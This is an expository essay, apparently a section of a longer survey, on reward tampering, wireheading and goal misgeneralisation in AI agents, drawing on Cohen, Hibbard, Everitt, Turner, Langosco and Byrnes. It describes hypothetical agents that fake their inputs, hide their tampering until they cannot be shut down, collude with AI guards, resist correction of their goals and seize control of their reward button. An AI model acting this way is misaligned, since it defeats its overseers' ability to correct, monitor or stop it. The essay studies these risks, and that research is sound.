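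- The part of the observation that isn't reward can carry everything the inner environment reports, including the true reward, so faking costs the agent no information.
- The agent already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn this, but they don't prove it.
- The box always obeys the agent, and nothing in the inner environment can interfere with it.

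Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. The assumption about the box is especially unrealistic because the owner of a real greenhouse could remove the movable nozzle without touching the program's code. An agent that relied on the nozzle would therefore have to protect both the nozzle and its code.

The equivalence also leaves open what an agent would do to survive. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use its box, and these would have very different consequences for the owner. A survival agent might also become timid. Suppose pressing a certain button makes its code disappear for one step and then return. Ring and Orseau argue that after enough experience the agent will never press the button again, even if the button has since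 become harmless, and so it may never learn something important.

Survival is harder for agents that blind themselves. A prediction-seeking agent needs to look outside to spot danger, but every look risks a wrong prediction. The reward-seeking agent has no such conflict, which makes it the most worrying of the three that fake their inputs. Still, an agent that wants to stay alive could do so without competing with people for resources, so it takes a further argument to show that it would compete.

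### The message and what it is about

Ring and Orseau assumed from the start that their agent was after reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) instead consider an agent that treats reward as information about its goal and has to work out what that information refers to. They find that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

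Michael Cohen explains the idea with a magic box in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, which removes the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing. But the agent still has to receive the number, so the designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits from the picture and passes them to the agent as its reward.

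The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen borrowed these terms from the problem of distal content in philosophy. As with the soil and the probe, the two numbers always match until something comes between the box and the camera, so watching alone would not tell the agent which hypothesis is right.

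An agent could distinguish the distal and proximal hypotheses by experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a piece of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, predicts 0.4. The proximal hypothesis, that the reward is the number the camera sees, predicts 0.9. The reward comes through the camera, so the agent gets 0.9. Any test that separates the two hypotheses will favour the proximal one, even if the designers meant the reward to be about the world.

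One interviewer asks whether the designers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

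Replacing rewards with another kind of feedback doesn't remove the problem either. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns by watching which actions people choose, or from people's comparisons of its own actions. This feedback reaches the agent through some physical process, and the agent might conclude that its goal is to control that process.

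An agent that plans far ahead has good reason to try the experiment. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it can use one of them to hold up a paper marked 1. If the distal hypothesis is right, it loses at most the 0.6 it would have earned on that step. If the proximal hypothesis is right, it gains an extra 0.4 on every step, or 400 in total. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. An agent that cared only about the next reward would need a probability above 60%.

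### Protecting the camera

After the experiment, the agent could tape a paper marked 1 over the camera. The Lebowski essays more or less stop here, with a contented machine. But the tape can peel, and the owner can remove it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about the research, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate any real person who could take it down. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that faking its input doesn't impair the agent's thinking.

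Cohen argues that the agent would keep using more energy because it can never be certain its reward is safe. When an interviewer suggests that it might be satisfied with sealing off its surroundings and keeping people out, Cohen asks, "But what if a comet comes?" Suppose the agent has a 99.9999% chance of receiving full reward for the next million years, and a comet defence system would raise this to 99.99999%. If any failure would lose it all of that reward, the system adds about 0.9 years of full reward on average. The agent's objective doesn't penalise energy use, so it builds the system and looks for the next threat. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would eventually leave people without the energy to grow food.

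Cohen argues that an agent that hacked its own memory to keep the reward at its maximum would succeed only until someone noticed and switched the computer off. Although this hack might seem easier, it is a poor way to collect reward over the long term, and an agent that understood this would avoid doing anything conspicuous until people could no longer stop it. If he is right, less capable agents would behave differently. Agents that foresaw a shutdown but couldn't prevent it would have reason not to tamper, while agents that couldn't foresee one might tamper clumsily and get caught, which would at least give people some warning.

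The essay discusses an off-switch for an agent that ignores the possibility of anyone using the switch. Before people notice a problem, the agent might have launched a second program to protect its reward channel. That program could keep guarding the channel after the computer receiving the reward has stopped running.

People might also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen thinks this fails if the guards are reward-maximisers too, because a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they don't interfere. Even two equally matched agents would have reason to cooperate, since one comet defence system could protect both. Hear This Idea's interviewers suggest giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other, and point out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thinks a permanent standoff would be unstable, partly because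 an agent that lost people's trust would be at a serious disadvantage. This part of the case relies more on intuition than the camera experiment does.

Cohen says that an agent that accepted the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the number on the magic box high, although by assumption the results would be good. A more useful comparison replaces the magic box with a person who types in how satisfied they are. An agent that aims at the person's satisfaction has a reason not to take over the world, because the person would probably object, but one that aims at the typed number can remove the person from the keyboard. Here the input-directed goal is more dangerous because, unlike the world-directed goal, it doesn't depend on what people want.

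Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contained earlier versions of both parts of this argument. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes wireheading as one way for an AI to satisfy its instructions without doing what people meant. It also describes "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for some goal. An AI told to make exactly ten paperclips may finish them and then keep using resources to become more certain that there are ten. Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the reward itself, so that a wireheading agent seeks resources instead of becoming idle.

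But paperclips are things in the world, so the demand for certainty comes from maximising, not from having an input-directed goal. An agent that stopped once it was 95% sure of its reward wouldn't need the comet defence system. A comment below the reading group's summary proposes allowing for uncertainty in roughly this way, but adds that Bostrom considered similar ideas and still thought such an AI would be extremely hard to constrain. If he is right, pursuing inputs doesn't make an agent safe, but the energy argument alone doesn't show that it makes an agent more dangerous than one that pursues paperclips just as thoroughly.

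### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on six assumptions. In the essay, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for very advanced agents whose developers don't try to make it fail. Cohen deliberately sets these estimates high, which overstates the chances of a safe outcome.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails | Share of agents for which it would fail |
|---|---|---|
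| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | 10% | at least 5% |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% | at least 40% |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | 25% | at least 35% |
| 4. Experiments to separate the hypotheses are possible and cheap | 30% | at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | 15% | at least 10% |
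| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | 5% | at least 1% |

Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every such agent will violate at least one of the assumptions. Even after accounting for other routes to safety, such as laws against dangerous designs, Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

The first four assumptions lead to the faked input, and the last two lead from there to a takeover. Assumption 6 adds little to the argument, because by "sufficiently advanced" Cohen means capable of taking over the world if it wanted to. The essay doesn't claim that human-level AI would pose this danger. Assumption 5 is unlikely to fail, but the takeover conclusion depends on it. Without it, the agent might tape over its camera and lock the door, but the argument would give no reason to expect it to control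 the world's energy. Cohen accepts that a suitable design could make assumption 5 fail, for example by sealing the agent and its human operator in a room together and ending the task if anything threatens the seal.

Of the assumptions behind the claim that the agent would fake its input, 2, 3 and 4 are the most open to doubt, by Cohen's estimates. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates assumption 2, so rational experimentation isn't inevitable. Assumption 1 looks safer, but it includes a claim that many researchers dispute, that a trained agent would be trying to get reward at all.

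Assumption 3 matters most for the question of grounding. Cohen thinks it would probably fail for a program that had only ever seen chessboards. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves Earth, a computer simulating a chess game and a memory cell that records who won. The chess program would have no reason to waste moves testing the complicated hypothesis. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world probably needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis is only a small addition to what it already knows.

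The agents that Cohen and colleagues worry about therefore have a detailed model of the physical world, including the equipment that delivers their rewards. A program whose model contained only a stream of numbers could still have a goal about its inputs, and it might stumble on the wet probe by trial and error. But it couldn't plan to guard a camera that wasn't in its model. If such a program turned out to be harmless, that would be because its model left out the physical world, and a version with the same goal and a better model might not be harmless.

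## The case that a world model lets goals reach past the inputs

An agent that receives only signals can still judge its plans by their predicted effects on the world. Suppose the greenhouse program has a model that includes the soil, the probe and the movable nozzle, and uses it to compare two plans. If it waters the bed, it predicts a 95% chance of moist soil and a 90% chance that the number from the cable will be in range. If it wets only the probe, it predicts a 5% chance of moist soil and a 99% chance that the number will be in range. The program will wet the probe if it scores plans by the number, but it will water the bed if it scores them by the soil's moisture, even though it learned about soil only through that cable.

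If such a program is possible, it can have a goal about the soil without direct access to it. It needs only a model with a variable that stands for the soil and a rule that scores plans by that variable.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), replying to Ring and Orseau in *Model-based Utility Functions*, designed an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of some dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard believes that they are in the kitchen and, hearing nothing, that they are resting. Hibbard cares about their happiness and judges it from this mental model, not from what is in view. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees, but it only updates a model of a make-believe world.

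Let h be the agent's history so far. The agent adopts the program q that best explains h, which is the one with the highest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce this history, and ρ(q) is higher for shorter programs. The model q has internal states that the agent never observes. If z is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

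The agent scores each possible sequence of hidden states and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of its sequence. If moist soil scores 1 and dry soil scores 0, u(h) is the probability that the soil is moist, given everything the agent has done and observed.

An agent's own actions can greatly change what it should infer from an observation. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the bed is moist, and then the probe, which is right 90% of the time, reads "moist". If the agent has left the probe alone, the chance rises to about 32%. If it has just wetted the probe, the chance stays at 5%, because the probe would have read "moist" whether or not the bed was. This is why Hibbard requires utility to depend on actions as well as observations. An agent that left its own actions out of the calculation could raise its utility by fooling itself.

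### Why the agent declines the delusion box

Faking an observation gains this agent nothing and usually makes it do worse. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a hidden bit in the environment takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the bit's next value. It can normally see the bit, but it can also override its own observation with any value. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it overrides the observation permanently, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the observation alone.

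Hibbard's agent learns that something lies behind its observations partly by tampering with them. When it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. Cohen's agent runs a similar experiment by holding a piece of paper in front of its camera, and concludes that its reward depends on the camera. Both agents reason correctly, but Hibbard's agent only has to find out what exists, because its designer has already made the hidden bit its goal. Cohen's agent has to infer its goal, and its only evidence is a reward that comes through the camera.

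A variable that explains several sensors, and that the agent still relies on when it has interfered with one of them, is a much better candidate for being about soil than anything in the program with one probe. A sceptic could still deny that a variable in a program's model is really about soil. But even if it stood only for whatever produces the agent's readings, as with the brain in the vat, it would stand for something outside the inputs. The sceptic might instead accept that the variable is about soil and count this as a form of grounding. That would save the claim that systems without grounding pursue their inputs, but the claim would then apply to fewer systems than it seemed to.

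Hibbard's agent judges every possible future by its present values. His later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to a person avoiding methamphetamine. Hibbard predicts that addiction would destroy the desire for good health and close relationships, a future that looks bad to someone who cares about those things now. He also proves that an agent that can rewrite its utility function will keep the one it has, because it uses that function to evaluate the rewritten version. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Because the proof applies equally to an agent that pursues reward, it can explain why an agent would keep its goal but doesn't show that the goal would be about the world.

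Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In addition, losing information hurts the agent only if the environment is unpredictable. If the bit followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn the pattern, blind itself and go on guessing correctly, though it would still have no reason to fake anything.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general version of the argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the state of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains no utility by corrupting its sensors. But sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can depend on what a sensor reports. If utility is whatever the sensor reports, even an agent with a perfect model of the chessboard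 will set the sensor to report a win.

### Diagrams of what an agent has reason to change

Everitt and colleagues wanted to find out which designs remove the reasons for tampering, and under what assumptions. They used causal influence diagrams, in which a square is a decision, a diamond is something the agent maximises and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing may causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

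A diagram of the greenhouse would have a path from the agent's decision, through the soil and the probe, to the reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on such a path. If the agent also reads a thermometer that the reward code ignores, every path from the thermometer to the reward runs through the agent's later decisions. The agent's only reason to interfere with the thermometer would then be to make it more informative, perhaps by wiping off dust. Because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal of tampering but can't prove that the agent has one.

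They illustrate tampering with the reward function in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two numbers, each either 1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and the agent can flip either number by standing on its square. At the start, the numbers are mistakenly set to reward rocks instead of diamonds, but visiting the human user's square corrects them.

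One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts future states and scores them all with the reward function it has now. If Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time, and k is the present, the agent maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Rewriting the function then no longer makes a given future look better. But it would still change what the agent does later, so the result depends on whether the agent plans for that change.

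| Agent | What happens to the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | It sets both numbers to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function, plans for later changes | It avoids the user and keeps the mistaken function | Rocks |
| Uses the current function, ignores later changes | It doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the function | Diamonds |

An agent that plans for later changes to its goal will protect its present one, even if it is a mistake, while an agent that ignores those changes is easier to correct. Both results depend on further assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

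Judging future results by the current reward function isn't enough to direct a goal at the world. The greenhouse program's reward code takes the number from the cable as its input. A program that applied today's code to the numbers it expected tomorrow would leave the code alone but still wet the probe.

### Diamonds taped to the camera

Another version of the gridworld allows this kind of tampering. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. By standing on a special square, the agent adds a fake diamond to one of the four, like a small picture taped to its camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 6) that an ordinary reinforcement learning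 agent may have an instrumental goal of tampering with the inputs to its reward function. The gridworld shows that this can happen, but the claim doesn't cover how often it would.

They remark that an agent has some reason to keep its observations informative if the reward function uses the same ones, since a picture over the camera lens may hide something the agent needs to see. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera. It can also be too weak when they share a camera, as in the gridworld, where the agent still gets the most reward by covering the lens.

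A reward function that depends on everything the agent has done and observed could prevent input tampering. According to Claim 7, some such function does so if there is a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. In the gridworld, the function could reward the agent only for taking one step up, then stepping to the right and stopping. But a designer who already knew those moves could program them in directly.

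Everitt and colleagues also develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. An agent that plans often condenses its history into a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for things it can't observe directly. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the latest picture. An agent that knows it has taped a diamond to its lens doesn't believe there is another real diamond, so it gets no extra reward.

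The agent might still have a reason to interfere with its own model. Suppose its present model encodes 90% confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model would encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). With a fixed reward function, the update would encourage the opposite behaviour even though the world had not changed. According to Claim 8, an agent that plans for such changes may have an instrumental goal of preserving its present model, which could lead it to resist improvements. According to Claim 9, an agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal of influencing its model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

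Claim 9 doesn't guarantee that the agent will gather real diamonds. For that, the belief state must contain the relevant facts, and the reward function must interpret them correctly.

Whether the belief state contains the facts depends on what the agent might observe later. Representing the positions of real diamonds helps a model predict observations only if those diamonds could come into view again. In the gridworld they can, because the agent can clear its lens. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the model could predict every future picture without representing any real diamonds.

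Accurate beliefs are also not enough if the reward function misinterprets them. Suppose the greenhouse owner finds an entry in the program's belief state that has always been high when the bed was moist, and rewards the program for keeping it high. But the entry represents dark soil. The program can then collect full reward by spreading soot over the bed, without tampering with its sensors or its model, while correctly believing that the soil is dry. Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of failure as an agent gaming the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

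The failure is hard to rule out in neural networks because designers can't easily tell what a network's internal states represent. They might try asking the agent what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this task as training an agent to answer a question about a variable in its environment by reporting that variable's value. The definition assumes that every variable already has a unique name, but in the greenhouse, the owner's mistake was to give an entry the wrong name.

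### Pointing at the apricot

Someone therefore has to direct the goal at the right variable. In Hibbard's other example, the designer describes it, roughly as "the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits. A designer could similarly write "John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to find John Smith in its model. The method fails if nothing fits the description or if several things do. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) contrasts learned models with the case of a self-driving car, whose engineers supply the model and can define the goal in that model's terms. When an agent learns its own model, the designers have to write a procedure for finding the variable before they know what the model will contain.

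Arbital's apricot problem shows why several variables are likely to fit. Besides the reward R and the outcome people want, E₁ (here the apricot), the toy version includes the picture from the agent's camera, S, and the agent's action, A. The apricot, the observer's belief that there is an apricot, and the press of the reward button all occur together as long as the designers restrict A. All three therefore fit the description "whatever explains the reward in training". The distality problem thus recurs inside the model. The agent may represent every link in the chain accurately, but its training still doesn't identify which link the designers meant.

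The article adds that the agent must eventually be able to interfere with S, for instance by putting a television screen in front of its camera. Otherwise the agent might pass the test by pursuing some feature of the picture that always happened to accompany apricots.

Arbital describes two approaches. One is causal identification, in which the designers single out E₁ while the agent is still passive, and build an agent that keeps pursuing E₁ as it gains more ways to act. The other is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly give it new and easier ways to get reward without an apricot, and at first an extra signal, Q, marks those rewards as fake. Then they switch Q off and check whether the agent uses each new ability to produce more apricots. Yudkowsky comments there that he thinks the second approach would be easier to try, but worries that it might only train the agent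 to avoid its own interference. He has more hope that an agent with a successfully identified goal would keep producing apricots if a stranger began to interfere with the reward button.

Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns the right goal from reward, which it treats as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world. The agent may take an action only if the probabilities it predicts for the resulting rewards match those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. Fixing the reward sensor at its maximum breaks this rule, because the agent would then be certain of a reward that its beliefs about utility make only possible. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum regardless of what happened. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate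 sensors.

But one candidate for the unknown utility function is "whatever the sensor reports", which is Cohen's proximal hypothesis in another form. It fits every reward the agent will ever receive. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might initially give it too little weight for it to matter. That might work, but Cohen doubts that the same assumption about initial bias will hold for an agent that understands cameras and computers.

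The agent's model might not contain the variable that the designers want. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well, so observations alone can't identify the true ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the possibility that an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that human concepts cannot express. It also describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other. If moist soil meets conditions like these, a good model of the greenhouse should contain something that translates into it. Goals such as a person's health or happiness may be harder cases.

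### What a world model leaves open

Capable agents probably have world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent of any design that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof gives a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose someone wants to know p, the probability that an hour of watering will make a dry bed moist. They give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press button A and then try to have at most k of its next 100 waterings succeed, or press button B and try to have more than k succeed. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it presses B when k is 20 and A when k is 95, and switches at around 70, then p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

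The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate, so it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need such a model.

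None of this shows what the agent would pursue if left to itself. The method infers the model from the agent's behaviour on goals that the person running it chooses, so it doesn't use any goal the agent may have of its own. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so the reading can't differ from the actual state of the soil. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but still defines the goals by real states of the world. The result can fail for goals about observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can do as well as possible at all such goals without knowing what its actions do. An agent may therefore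 need much less knowledge of the world to achieve goals about its inputs than to achieve goals about the world.

An agent can also know the world well and use that knowledge only to control its inputs. Hibbard's agent watches the hidden bit because its utility function rewards correct guesses. If the function instead gave 1 whenever the observation was "true", an agent with the same model would override the observation and earn 1 on every step. Hibbard wrote the utility function by hand, but designers can't directly write the goals that a system acquires through training.

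## The case that training does not make reward the goal

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent pursues reward because its designers wrote reward into the rule it uses to choose actions. A trained neural network has no such rule. Instead, a training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's many numerical parameters. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a system trained this way will not, by default, pursue reward as its main goal, and still defends most of that view in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025).

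### What an update strengthens

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The network is a policy: it gives every action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. After an episode with total reward R, the algorithm changes the parameters θ in the direction

R · Σₜ ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each term in the sum is the direction of change that most increases the probability of the action the agent took at time t. Reward appears in the expression only as a multiplier, so a large reward makes the agent's actions in that episode much more likely and a small reward makes them slightly more likely.

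Suppose the greenhouse program faces a dry bed and has a 49.5% chance of waiting, a 49.5% chance of opening the valve and a 1% chance of wetting the probe. It opens the valve and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, with one parameter per action and a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of opening the valve to about 72% and lowers the probability of wetting the probe to about 0.9%. Wetting the probe would have earned the same reward, but this doesn't affect the update because the program didn't do it. If the program ever does wet the probe, the next update will make that action more likely too.

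In a large network the same parameters serve many situations, so the update after a rewarded action strengthens whatever computation led to it. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot is running computations that recognise trash and reach for it, so those grow stronger. A computation like "do this because it will bring reward" grows stronger only if the robot was already running it. Turner asks why anyone would expect the robot to start out thinking about reward any more than about, say, the room's blue walls.

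The robot may eventually learn what the button does. By then, on Turner's account, it wants the trash put away. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Hibbard's agent kept its utility function for much the same reason.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in sight, training favours reaching red things as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

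Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, and in the greenhouse that policy could well use the nozzle. But the proofs typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did this would soon damage itself, for example by driving down a staircase.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. That part assumed that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not the default.

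### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of an agent learning a goal other than the reward comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game, in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

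Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. It can be hard to detect from scores alone. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed. The trained agent ran past coins it could have collected, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

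It takes some argument to call "reach the right-hand end" a goal and not just a malfunction. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a sequence of moves. One says that an agent with some reward function R produced it, and the other that an unguided device did. The probability of the moves τ under the first explanation is

p(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the probability given to each reward function beforehand. In a small gridworld, where they could calculate this, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location came out as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved scored 0.07. The calculation is too heavy for CoinRun, so there the case depends on how purposeful the behaviour looks.

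One system can contain more than one target. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials where it got that far. So the actor hadn't learned to pursue the coin, the reward, or even the end of the level, which its own critic rated highly.

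Small changes in training produced a different goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These agents saw the same kind of pixels as the original agent and got the same reward for a coin, but in their training, going right did not always get the coin.

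When several solutions fit a learning system's experience equally well, the one it learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its rewards had favoured colour over shape.

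The coin experiment shows that an agent can be trained successfully on a perfectly specified reward without learning a goal that tracks that reward outside training. It doesn't show that the learned goal was about the world. "Move right" may be little more than a rule about which key to press, and an agent that pursued points but believed they were always on the right would have behaved identically.

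### Wanting the button

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that learns as the brain does, reaches a related conclusion about agents that plan with a world model. *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the value function, a learned estimate (like the one in Q-learning) that the agent uses to judge plans. The agent chooses using only the value function, and the reward that arrives afterwards corrects that function. Byrnes's example, like Hibbard's, is a person who refuses an addictive drug.

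In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes says that such agents tend to want salient things in the world that came just before reward, and don't primarily want the reward signal. Suppose an agent gets reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. If the agent can see the button, it will probably come to want the button to be pressed, and will seize it if it can. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knows exactly how buttons work.

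Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 10 and short-circuiting its wire would give 100. An agent that has pressed the button many times but never shorted the wire might value pressing at 10 and shorting the wire at 2, because shorting it would wreck the button. The agent leaves the wire alone. If it ever shorts the wire, and that one trial moves its estimate halfway to the reward, the estimate rises to 51 and the agent prefers shorting the wire from then on.

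Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) explains how someone could deliberately make an agent want its reward button pressed, though it calls this a terrible plan overall. The agent should already understand the world reasonably well. It needs to experience a few actual presses, because hearing about the button isn't enough. It also needs to see each press, perhaps on a video feed, so that something visible reliably comes right before the reward. Other drives, such as curiosity, should be much weaker or switched off. The owner can then offer presses in exchange for work. Byrnes imagines giving the agent $100,000 and promising a press if it turns this into $1 billion, with a year's delay for lawyers and accountants to check for wrongdoing.

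An agent that wants the button to be pressed has a goal about the world, since a false signal that someone had pressed it wouldn't satisfy the agent. The owner still has reason to worry, because Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to take control of the button.

### The ladder

One commenter on the earlier essay doubts that an agent would keep caring about the button. A very simple agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed, because they look the same as the real thing. A somewhat smarter one would care about the actual button. An even smarter one would notice the wire behind the button, and then the circuit it leads to. The commenter thinks designers would struggle to stop this progression at the right point.

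Byrnes answers that an agent can understand a rung without wanting it. He likes to think he is fairly smart, for example, but he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. His account implies that different things keep the agent away from the rungs on either side of the button.

| Rung | Does reward follow if the agent tries it? | What Byrnes's account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the button | No | The agent tries it, is disappointed and loses interest |
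| The button | Yes | The agent wants it pressed |
| The wire behind it | Yes | The agent may avoid it, but is hooked once it tries it |
| The reward circuit | Yes | The same as for the wire |

If an agent keeps learning, experience corrects it when it values something too far back in the chain of causes that leads to reward. Experience doesn't similarly correct an agent that bypasses the reward button and shorts the wire, because this really does bring reward. The agent keeps pursuing the button because it has never tried shorting the wire and judges that plan by values it formed without doing so. Byrnes accepts that wireheading is an attractor in the sense that an agent that tries it once can easily continue.

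How likely the agent is to keep the button as its goal therefore depends on how it explores. An agent that tries things at random is unlikely to open a wall, find the right wire and short it by accident. The greenhouse program might wet its probe in the first week, because the nozzle is nearby and takes one action to use. Shortcuts that take few actions are the most likely to become goals, regardless of what the agent understands about them.

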